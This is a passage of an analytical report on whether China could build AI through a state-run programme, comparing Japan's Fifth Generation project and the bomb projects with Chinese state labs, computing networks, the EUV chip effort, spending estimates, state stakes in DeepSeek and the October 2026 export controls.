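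MITI created a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and eight electronics companies lent it researchers. It had about 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 by the end of 1990. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) puts spending over the ten years at about 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million. MITI had expected the companies to match the government's money, but they contributed only staff, and the government paid for them. This suggests that the companies expected to earn little from the results.

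The hardware fell behind first, because ICOT designed special machines to run its logic language while chip makers elsewhere were improving general-purpose processors every year for a much larger market. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) says the failure foreign researchers mentioned most was the lack of commercially competitive hardware. Tick had worked at ICOT and was sympathetic to it, but acknowledged that critics could call its plan a naive attempt to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors.

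The approach to AI fared no better. By the mid-1980s other methods looked more promising, including neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of today's frontier models, but these methods fell outside ICOT's research plan. According to a 1992 article in Nature that Ray quotes, MITI had told the finance ministry that it would build a 1,000-processor machine and "had no choice but to continue". Neural networks needed decades of further growth in computing power, so it would be unfair to blame MITI for missing the present AI boom. But a laboratory with more freedom could have tried neural networks.

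When ICOT presented its work in June 1992, its three largest machines had 256 processors each. NEC, one of the eight companies, left its logo off the equipment it had supplied. The New York Times, in a report that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, observed that Japan's ability to stay the course, usually considered a strength, had become a liability.

The government gave the software away, but the main programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. A follow-on project moved them to ordinary computers, with a budget of 1.3 billion yen a year, down from 7.2 billion in 1991. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that a committee set up by MITI judged the research good but too far from what the market needed for companies to sell it within a few years.

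The project did have successes. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims that it produced the most powerful symbol-processing machines in the world, and Uchida reports that one of its programs proved open problems in algebra. Tick thought the main gain was a generation of engineers and professors who had learned to work across company lines. Ray counts 184 researchers, all under 35, who passed through the laboratory in ten years. These results are respectable for a research institute but fall well short of leadership in computing.

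MITI had done better when it was helping companies to catch up. From 1976 to 1980 it supported a project on very large scale integration, the technique of packing huge numbers of components onto a chip. The project cost 72 billion yen, of which the government paid 30 billion, and by 1980 Japanese firms led the world in such chips. American companies had already shown roughly where the technology was going, and all five Japanese participants could use the results in their own products. They did most of the work separately and kept much of it from each other. Ray cites the political scientist Daniel Okimoto's judgement that the companies would probably have made the same advances later without the project.

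### The reaction abroad

Foreign governments responded to the Fifth Generation announcement long before anyone knew whether the project would work. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed. In 1982 American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Congress later relaxed competition law to make such collaboration easier. In 1983 the US Defense Department began a ten-year Strategic Computing programme, whose goals included tanks that could navigate by themselves. The programme cost about $1 billion, more than twice what Japan spent.

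Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which ran for five years from 1983 and cost £350 million, £200 million of it public. It brought universities and companies together in about 200 projects. The official evaluators were disappointed with its effect on industry. British firms lost market share during the programme, and several large ones passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership.

Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation project set off a global contest that lasted more than a decade. The project was civilian, published its research and welcomed foreign visitors, but officials abroad were still alarmed because they judged it by MITI's record in chips and computers. Ray notes that Japan's competitors also cited the project extensively to justify more government intervention at home. Treleaven,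 in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers its main effect outside Japan to be the change in how governments organised research.

### Which precedent fits AI

Three differences might explain why the bomb projects succeeded and the Fifth Generation did not. The bomb makers had a fixed goal, a single customer and strict secrecy, while ICOT faced commercial technology that kept advancing, companies with many customers of their own, and an open exchange of research. The German uranium project and the VLSI project show that none of these differences explains the outcomes on its own.

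| Programme | Goal | Customer | Exchange of results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Fixed | The US military | Secret | First atomic bomb, 1945 |
| German uranium project | Fixed | The army until 1942 | Secret | No bomb |
| Two Bombs, One Satellite | Fixed, and mostly achieved by others already | The Chinese state | Secret | Atomic bomb 1964, hydrogen bomb 1967, satellite 1970 |
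| VLSI | Marked out by US firms | Companies with many buyers | Limited, even between members | World lead in chips by 1980 |
| Fifth Generation | Moving | Companies with many buyers | Open | Little commercial use |

Germany had the same physics as the United States, and its army wanted weapons, but the government never committed the money. Its failure shows that even a suitable problem does not produce a bomb unless the state gives it priority. The VLSI project succeeded in a commercial market, apparently because others had already shown which direction to take.

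AI arguably now has a fixed goal too. Developers know a general recipe, which is to train large neural networks with more computing power, and a state can buy chips and electricity much as Groves bought uranium plants. Followers also know what is possible. Chinese laboratories, for example, know from Anthropic's Mythos that a model can find software flaws at that level.

But the recipe for AI is less dependable than nuclear physics. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood, and that new abilities surprise even a model's developers. A ministry can therefore order a data centre of a certain size without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. AI also has no equivalent of the test explosion, after which everyone agrees that the goal has been reached. And the frontier keeps moving. Unlike China's 1964 bomb,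 which stayed dangerous after the United States built a better one, a hacking model loses much of its value once defenders have a stronger one.

Whether a state AI programme has one customer or many depends on what the state wants AI for. An intelligence service that commissions a hacking model is a single customer that can specify what it needs, test the result and ignore the price, as governments did with nuclear weapons. China's AI Plus programme involves millions of users, whose complaints and payments show developers what to fix. Private firms in China have outcompeted the state in this kind of market before. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) recounts how Stone Emerging Industries, founded in 1984 as the country's first private computer company, quickly overtook state-led efforts to build software for typing Chinese characters and counted government ministries among its first clients.

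Groves and Zhou did not have to compete for physicists with private companies building their own bombs. Moving the best AI engineers to a state laboratory would weaken the companies they left, much as China's weapons programme took teachers away from the country's universities.

Secrecy is the least convincing of the three explanations. ICOT shared its research freely and still failed, because its plan left little room for other people's discoveries. The bomb projects kept their results secret but drew heavily on outside knowledge. The Manhattan Project used British research and refugee scientists, and China's programme depended on people who had trained abroad. A secret AI laboratory could do the same by reading other developers' papers and studying their open-weight models. The leading American developers already withhold their best methods and continue to advance. If Beijing sealed off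 the whole industry, however, a state laboratory would have far less Chinese work to learn from.

A Chinese state programme therefore looks most promising where it has a narrow task, a government customer and existing foreign technology to match. Those conditions favour catching up, as the VLSI project and China's nuclear weapons programme did. They give less reason to expect a lasting lead. Of the successful projects discussed here, only the Manhattan Project achieved something no country had done before, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years.

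## What the Chinese state builds itself: laboratories, computing and chips

The Chinese government funds several AI laboratories, is linking the country's data centres into one network, and runs a secret project to build advanced chipmaking machines. Of the three, the chip project is most like the bomb programme, because it has a fixed goal and a foreign product to copy, and some of its engineers work under false names. The state-funded laboratories are more open, and China's best AI models come from private companies.

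### The laboratories

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with state backing and openly aims to build AGI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its head, Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The institute has recruited about 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, some of whom trained under US government programmes. The bomb programme also relied on returnees. But Zhu was comparing the projects' importance, not their budgets or powers, and the head of a laboratory has every reason to do so when speaking to the government.

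BIGAI is pursuing Zhu's "small data, big task" approach, which aims for a machine that can learn from a few examples and then do many different things, as people can. The institute therefore studies cognition and the brain. It has chosen not to build the large language models that American companies favour, which learn from enormous amounts of text. If Zhu's approach worked, China's shortage of advanced chips would matter much less. So far, though, the large advances in AI have come from large language models, and BIGAI has not produced a frontier model.

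The Wuhan project relies on "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world. CSET describes plans to use it in scientific research, factories, commerce and the state's supervision of social activities, and to improve it with the data this produces. The project is meant to prepare for a nationwide rollout. A government can give developers access to a whole city more easily than a company can, so the project is a sensible one for a state to try. But it has not produced a frontier model either, and although CSET expects that it could lead to AGI, the method is unproven.

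The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government, began building large language models early. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, or weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Wu Dao used only a fraction of them for any given request, so the comparison overstated the difference, but it was still among the largest models in the world at the time. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, led the project. Z.ai's models are now far better known than the academy's. The academy has since turned mostly to open tools and specialised models, such as those for search and robots.

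The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the best recent record. On 4 February 2026 it published Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model for scientific work. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) reports that the model contains 512 "experts", or smaller networks, and uses eight at a time, so only about 22 billion parameters are active at once. The laboratory made it by enlarging an earlier model, Intern-S1, and training it on another 6 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text or images. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory's technical report, training was only about 20 percent less efficient than for the earlier model, although the new one was four times the size.

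Its successor, Intern-S2-Preview, followed in August with 397 billion parameters. The laboratory designed it to carry out long research tasks with software tools and to forecast series of measurements. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes how researchers trained one version to reason and another to act as an agent, then used both to teach a single model. They drew on other developers' open models for some of the training examples and ran the agent version in third-party software, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Unlike Japan's ICOT, the Shanghai laboratory readily adopts methods and tools from elsewhere.

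The Chinese Academy of Sciences also concentrates its AI work on science. In July 2026 a team it led launched version 2.0 of ScienceOne Omni, which Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026) describes as a dedicated foundation for scientific tasks. Companies have less to gain from a model for studying proteins or crystals than from one that writes software, so scientific models are a natural field for public laboratories. They are also quite different from the all-purpose models described in most forecasts of a state AI programme.

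### The computing networks

The national computing network, the larger of two Chinese networks with similar names, is meant to supply computing power across the country much as a grid supplies electricity. The leadership formally approved it in April 2026 as one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water and power, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The plan includes eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters. It sends computing work from the crowded east to regions with plenty of wind and solar power, such as Inner Mongolia, where green electricity costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

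According to official figures, China's computing capacity for AI reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the figure refers to the 16-bit calculations common in AI training, it equals the capacity of roughly 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about one and a half times that of Colossus 2, a single American data centre.

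Private companies own much of China's computing capacity. Of the country's 30 leading private computing companies, 20 had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The state connects such facilities and runs a marketplace where over 200 providers offer computing services to more than 10,000 businesses. Its role is closer to steering the industry than to running a state programme. Developers usually train a frontier model on many thousands of chips close together, but the network's chips are spread across China, so it isn't equivalent to one giant computer.

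State ownership of data centres may grow. China Mobile, a state telecoms company, is building AI data-centre parks that will each draw about a gigawatt, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). In June, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a draft plan for China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms to operate most of a new nationwide set of data centres. Government borrowing would help pay for it, and at least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). Under this plan, private laboratories would depend more on computing power that the state controls.

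The smaller network, SCNet, links more than 30 supercomputing centres. It opened to users in April 2024 and serves over a thousand government agencies, companies, universities and research institutes. SCNet launched an AI agent for research on 23 December 2025, a month after the United States announced the Genesis Mission, its own government programme for AI in science.

A scientist gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent divides the task into steps, reserves computing time, runs simulations, analyses the data and writes a report. It supports nearly 100 standard procedures in materials science, biotechnology and industrial AI.

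The claims about the agent's most impressive qualities come from official accounts. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, cites the state-run China Science Daily for the claim that the agent needs no constant human oversight. The claim that it cuts a day's work to about an hour comes from SCNet itself. The thousand institutions use the network, but the article calls them only "potential" users of the agent. It also warns that an agent with access to national supercomputers could leak government data or details of weapons systems.

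SCNet's agent is a state service that helps scientists use existing machines. It could speed up weapons research as well as civilian work, but its launch is not evidence that the state has its own frontier model.

### The chip programme

The chip programme fits the strict definition of a state-run programme better than any of the AI laboratories does. Its most ambitious part is an attempt to copy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost around $250 million each. Export controls have kept ASML from selling any to China.

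A team in Shenzhen finished a working prototype of a chipmaking machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but as of December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

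The government runs the project as part of a semiconductor strategy under Ding Xuexiang, an ally of Xi who heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei, which is not state-owned, coordinates firms and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers, and its chief executive reports to the country's leaders. If Reuters' sources are right, the state sets the project's goals, though Huawei does much of the organising. Most of the account rests on anonymous sources, but patents and recruitment notices support parts of it. The Chinese authorities did not comment.

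The methods resemble those of the 1960s. Former ASML engineers received identity cards with false names, and had to use those names even with old colleagues they recognised. Huawei staff on chip teams often sleep at work during the week. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components while a camera films each desk. They earn bonuses when they succeed.

A state recruitment drive that began in 2019 also offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One institute offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries and grants of up to 4 million yuan. The recruits included Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

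The main remaining gap is in the optics. ASML gets its mirrors from Carl Zeiss of Germany, and each takes months to make. The Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything as precise. It salvages parts from old ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. Even with good mirrors, going from prototype to product can take many years. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came only in 2019. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst, thinks China will succeed eventually, partly because it knows the technology works.

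Progress has been faster with older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In July 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) reported, citing one source, that a Shanghai company called Aishengna had started mass-producing them. Two state-owned shareholders founded the company in 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital, and it has since taken in teams from China's leading lithography firms. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Chipmakers can make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times.

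Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. In July the EUV prototype was still years from production. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that chipmakers need machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. The state can have a machine built, but it also has to satisfy commercial chipmakers. The bomb programme had no commercial customers to satisfy, and Japan's Fifth Generation programme failed to satisfy them.

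Much of the state's money for chips goes through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. Its third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together. The money came from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. The cost of the Shenzhen project is not public.

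### How much the state spends

There is no single reliable figure for China's state spending on AI. The best-known number, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, or around $60 billion a year, comes from the draft data-centre plan. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had already given this figure in January 2025, as the total investment their data infrastructure plans would bring about. Such a total could include a good deal of private money.

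China launched the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in 2025. Its 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) is a smaller but firmer figure. Lee (2026), in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, sets it beside $7.2 billion in US federal AI contracts, though the two are not directly comparable. The security company Recorded Future judged in 2025 that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded US federal and state funding combined.

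Private spending is easier to measure, but the estimates cover different things. Lee gives figures from Stanford University's AI Index and two financial firms, and Caixin Global (2026) summarises a report by the rating agency Moody's. An estimate by the Chinese investment bank CICC, in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), combines private and state money.

| Estimate | What it counts | China | United States |
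|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 | Private investment in AI | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast for 2026 | AI-related investment by leading internet companies | Over $70 billion | Five to seven times as much |
| Capital Group, 2026 | All capital spending by major technology companies | $118 billion | $791 billion |
| Moody's, 2026 | All capital spending by leading technology companies | $140–165 billion | Over $785 billion |
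| CICC, "recent years" | Private and state spending on AI | $165 billion | $563 billion |

Stanford's figures make China look weakest because they measure investors' money and miss most of what large companies spend from their own income. Moody's and Capital Group include that spending, but also count investment unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs tried to count only AI spending, but made its forecast in late 2025, before Chinese companies sharply increased their budgets. CICC's estimate is the only one here that adds state money, but it is hard to compare with the others because the period it covers is vague.

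Even if the state paid for the entire data-centre plan, the $60 billion a year would be less than half of what Moody's expects Chinese technology companies to spend in 2026, and under a tenth of the American companies' total. This rough upper estimate leaves out chips, local subsidies and the laboratories' own budgets. But the state would still have to spend several times as much to close the gap in private investment between Chinese and American companies.

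The gap in actual capacity is smaller. China had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and the United States had 52, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Caixin Global. The agency expects China to have 67 gigawatts and the United States 100 by 2030. Land and construction cost less in China. But a gigawatt of older chips does less computing than a gigawatt of the latest ones, so capacity measured in power probably understates the American lead.

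Lee also doubts that state money can replace customers. The state can pay for power lines, chip development and basic research, but data centres without customers will stand idle. American cloud companies sell computing power worldwide, while the largest Chinese ones earn 90 to 95 percent of their revenue at home.

### State models and private models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed comparison between a state laboratory's model and a leading private one. In its technical report it tested Intern-S1-Pro against Kimi K2.5, a model of similar size from Moonshot, and against American models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

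| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning (SciReasoner) | 55.5 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| Biological sequences (Biology-Instruction) | 52.5 | 10.7 | 12.0 |
| Materials (MatBench) | 72.8 | 60.0 | 64.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.6 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMO-Answer-Bench) | 77.3 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 74.3 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

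The state laboratory's model beat Moonshot's on eight of nine scientific tests, some by very wide margins. It also did better at following instructions and on one of the two tests of agents working with tools. It scored lower on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The gap in programming was more than ten points, and programming matters most for hacking and for speeding up AI research, the uses with the greatest strategic value.

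The largest scientific margins partly reflect specialised training. For example, the laboratory had trained Intern-S1-Pro on the dataset behind the biology test, which would give it a large advantage over an all-purpose model. Results from a much smaller model support this reading. *面向科学理解与生成，多模态科学基础模型“神珍”上线* (Jiang, 2026) reports that MKB, a model with about 11 billion parameters from the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, and the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro each won ten of 20 tests on biological sequences. With the right data, a state laboratory can lead in a narrow field without a frontier model.

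By the autumn of 2026 several state-backed teams were further training private companies' open-weight models instead of starting from their own. Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, describes six recent additions to SCNet's public model library, three of which state-backed teams had made this way. MKB is a fourth example.

| State-backed developer | Its model | The model underneath | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
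| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Atria Dawn Preview | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| Nex-AGI, a project of the Shanghai Innovation Institute | Nex-N2.5-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | DeepSeek |
| Zidong Taichu, which began at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | ZDTaichu5.0-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba |
| Shanghai Academy of AI for Science | MKB | Qwen3-VL-8B | Alibaba |

Private companies also build on each other's open models to save money, so this does not prove that the state laboratories cannot train their own. The Shanghai laboratory's choice is still significant because it already had a trillion-parameter model, yet it based Atria Dawn, an agent meant for research, engineering and professional work, on Z.ai's smaller one. Atria Dawn scored highest on five of 16 tests.

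State-backed teams seem good at this later stage of training. Zhao reports that Nex-N2.5-Max, the largest of these models, beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and loses to them on others. The Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S2 reportedly matches Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at advanced mathematics. These are official claims about selected tests, and a model that wins on a few of them may still be worse than its rivals in everyday use. China Telecom's new Xing4.0 is an exception to the borrowing, since Zhao names no private model underneath it. It is small, with 29 billion parameters.

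China's position near the frontier therefore depends mainly on its companies. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August 2026. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones. State laboratories can stay close behind the companies without spending much, as long as the companies keep publishing their weights. But those weights are a poor starting point for a government that wants an exclusive advantage, because its rivals can download them too.

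## How the Chinese state directs private AI companies

Most of the companies that train China's best models are private, but officials can influence them at nearly every stage of their work. City governments subsidise their computing, and state investors buy their shares. Regulators register their chatbots, and since October 2026 companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before taking certain AI technologies abroad. Different bodies hold these powers, and they often want different things from the same company.

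### Registering models and algorithms

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the registers of algorithms and public AI services. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026) lists the rules in force in February 2026, with separate provisions for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated text, images and sound. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and register any generative AI service that could sway public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August 2023, after regulators had cleared it.

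Registration lets the regulator block public products but gives it little control over research. The 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. Officials mainly check whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. In July 2026, ChinaTalk noted that the government did not seem to monitor new models for hacking or biological capabilities.

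Officials are taking more interest in such dangers. Amendments extending the Cybersecurity Law to AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in September, in the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, that the regulator had flagged biological risks and the loss of human control over AI.

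The rules also change between draft and final version. In April 2026 the regulator and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) found that the final text was softer overall than the December draft but stricter on protecting children.

### What the state owns in DeepSeek

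A small state shareholding can matter a good deal if it carries special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. More often, state funds invest alongside private investors, as they did in DeepSeek in 2026.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the company by leading its first funding round himself (Jiang, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). The National AI Industry Investment Fund also took part, and in July the company register listed its stake in DeepSeek as about 0.28 percent (东方财富网, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*, 2026).

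State investors had a much larger part in the second round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* revealed the details, and Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) gives its figures in Chinese. The first round's total in the table below is estimated from the published percentages.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
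| Share of the money from state investors | 2% | About 27% |
| Amount from state investors | About 1 billion yuan | About 28 billion yuan |
| Of which the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

The national fund supplied almost all the state money in the first round. In the second, China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The largest investors were private. The internet company Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman together contributed another 10 billion.

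The 27 percent is the state's share of the new money, not its stake in the company. The fund's 1 billion yuan bought 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in the first round, which implies that the company was worth roughly 360 billion yuan. If the October investors paid at least as much per share, the state's holdings from both rounds total at most a little over 6 percent, excluding any state money inside the private venture funds that also invested.

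The October investors hold their shares through a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Investors in such a partnership usually have no direct vote in the company it invests in, and the shareholding alone does not let the state tell DeepSeek what to build. A ByteDance-style right to a board seat is still possible, because side agreements do not appear in the register. Liang has repeatedly told investors that the goal is AGI.

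State investors could influence DeepSeek more through their other business with it. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and sell AI services to government offices, so DeepSeek may come to depend on them for money, computing power and customers.

### Computing, chips and customers

Local governments subsidise AI computing with vouchers that pay part of a company's bill at a data centre. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, first encouraged the vouchers in December 2023. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay in the journal American Affairs, says they typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, although Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. These sums greatly help a start-up but are tiny compared with the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in one round.

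The vouchers also favour Chinese chips. The city of Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost of computing on Chinese hardware and 30 percent on foreign hardware. According to Yu, state-linked cloud companies and data centres also have to buy domestic chips and receive informal guidance to move away from Nvidia. This guarantees Huawei and other Chinese chip makers a minimum number of customers.

Private laboratories have more choice of chips. DeepSeek doubled the target for its October funding round partly because the price of advanced Nvidia chips kept rising. But Chinese hardware is becoming a realistic alternative. On 6 July 2026 the delivery company Meituan published LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it had trained on 50,000 Chinese processors. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) calls this a first for a model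 of that size. If more laboratories follow, they will depend less on American export policy and more on suppliers that Beijing can influence.

Government offices and state-owned companies are also important customers. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI to be deeply integrated into 70 percent of six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies added targets for manufacturing, including 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. Officials who must meet these targets will buy AI products, which gives developers a reason to build what the officials need.

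Open-weight developers gain less from state demand than other AI companies do. In February 2025 China's three state telecoms companies began offering DeepSeek's models on their own cloud services. Because the weights were public, they did not need to buy anything from DeepSeek. State customers have more influence over a company that sells access to a closed model or makes its money by adapting models for each client.

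### Travel limits and the Manus order

Officials restrict travel by leading researchers mostly through informal instructions, so outsiders cannot tell how many people are affected. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials worried that travellers might give away confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to use in negotiations. By the summer of 2026, The Straits Times was reporting wider travel restrictions on staff at private firms.

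The case of Manus shows what officials were trying to prevent. The start-up became famous in the spring of 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026). In April 2026 the planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

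The Manus order is better evidence of state power than any shareholding, because the company and the government openly wanted different things and the government got its way, even though Manus had left China. But the government used that power to stop a foreign purchase, not to take Manus over or tell it what to develop.

Officials then tried to stop similar deals. New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect in July. That month the commerce ministry was also asking AI and chip companies how to keep Western buyers from acquiring star start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

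### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies. The commerce ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to the list on 28 August 2020, three weeks after President Trump moved against the video app TikTok, as Clifford Chance's *The legal landscape for artificial intelligence in Mainland China* recounts. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

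The 2026 proposal would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category under Chinese data law. It would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work, and of technology for generating malware. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists some AI chip designs among the restricted technologies.

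According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, a large model would be restricted if it used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. The United States used the same training threshold in its 2023 executive order. The ranking condition would keep the rule up to date, since it would restrict any Chinese model in the top ten, regardless of size or cost.

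According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The proposal would still not affect most of these companies' foreign business, because whether it applies depends on how the technology leaves China. The table follows the commerce ministry's explanation, which Xinhua published on the day of the announcement.

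| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
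| Installs a restricted, unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Exports a model trained on core data | Banned |

Publishing a model's weights sends them abroad, so the export controls would apply to a new release until it became public. The automatic licence, which the ministry describes with a phrase meaning roughly "file and export at once", is meant to make this a formality. But the company still has to tell the government before it publishes, and officials could later decide to examine certain applications more closely. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop these releases, though it is not doing so.

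It is less clear how the proposal would treat hacking. It would only restrict tools for finding software flaws, but frontier models can often write malware too, so its effect depends largely on whether officials apply the ban to such models or only to specialised tools. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said companies now wanted clearer practical guidance, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

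Officials began drafting the proposal in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading firms. The lawyers said the technical limits kept changing as the industry advanced, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

A requirement that companies register before exporting any technology on the proposed list took effect immediately, on 16 October. The commerce ministry describes this interim measure as a way to learn what companies want to export (CCTV News, 2026). Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions about this. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and registration continues until the final list takes effect.

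### Open-weight releases since July

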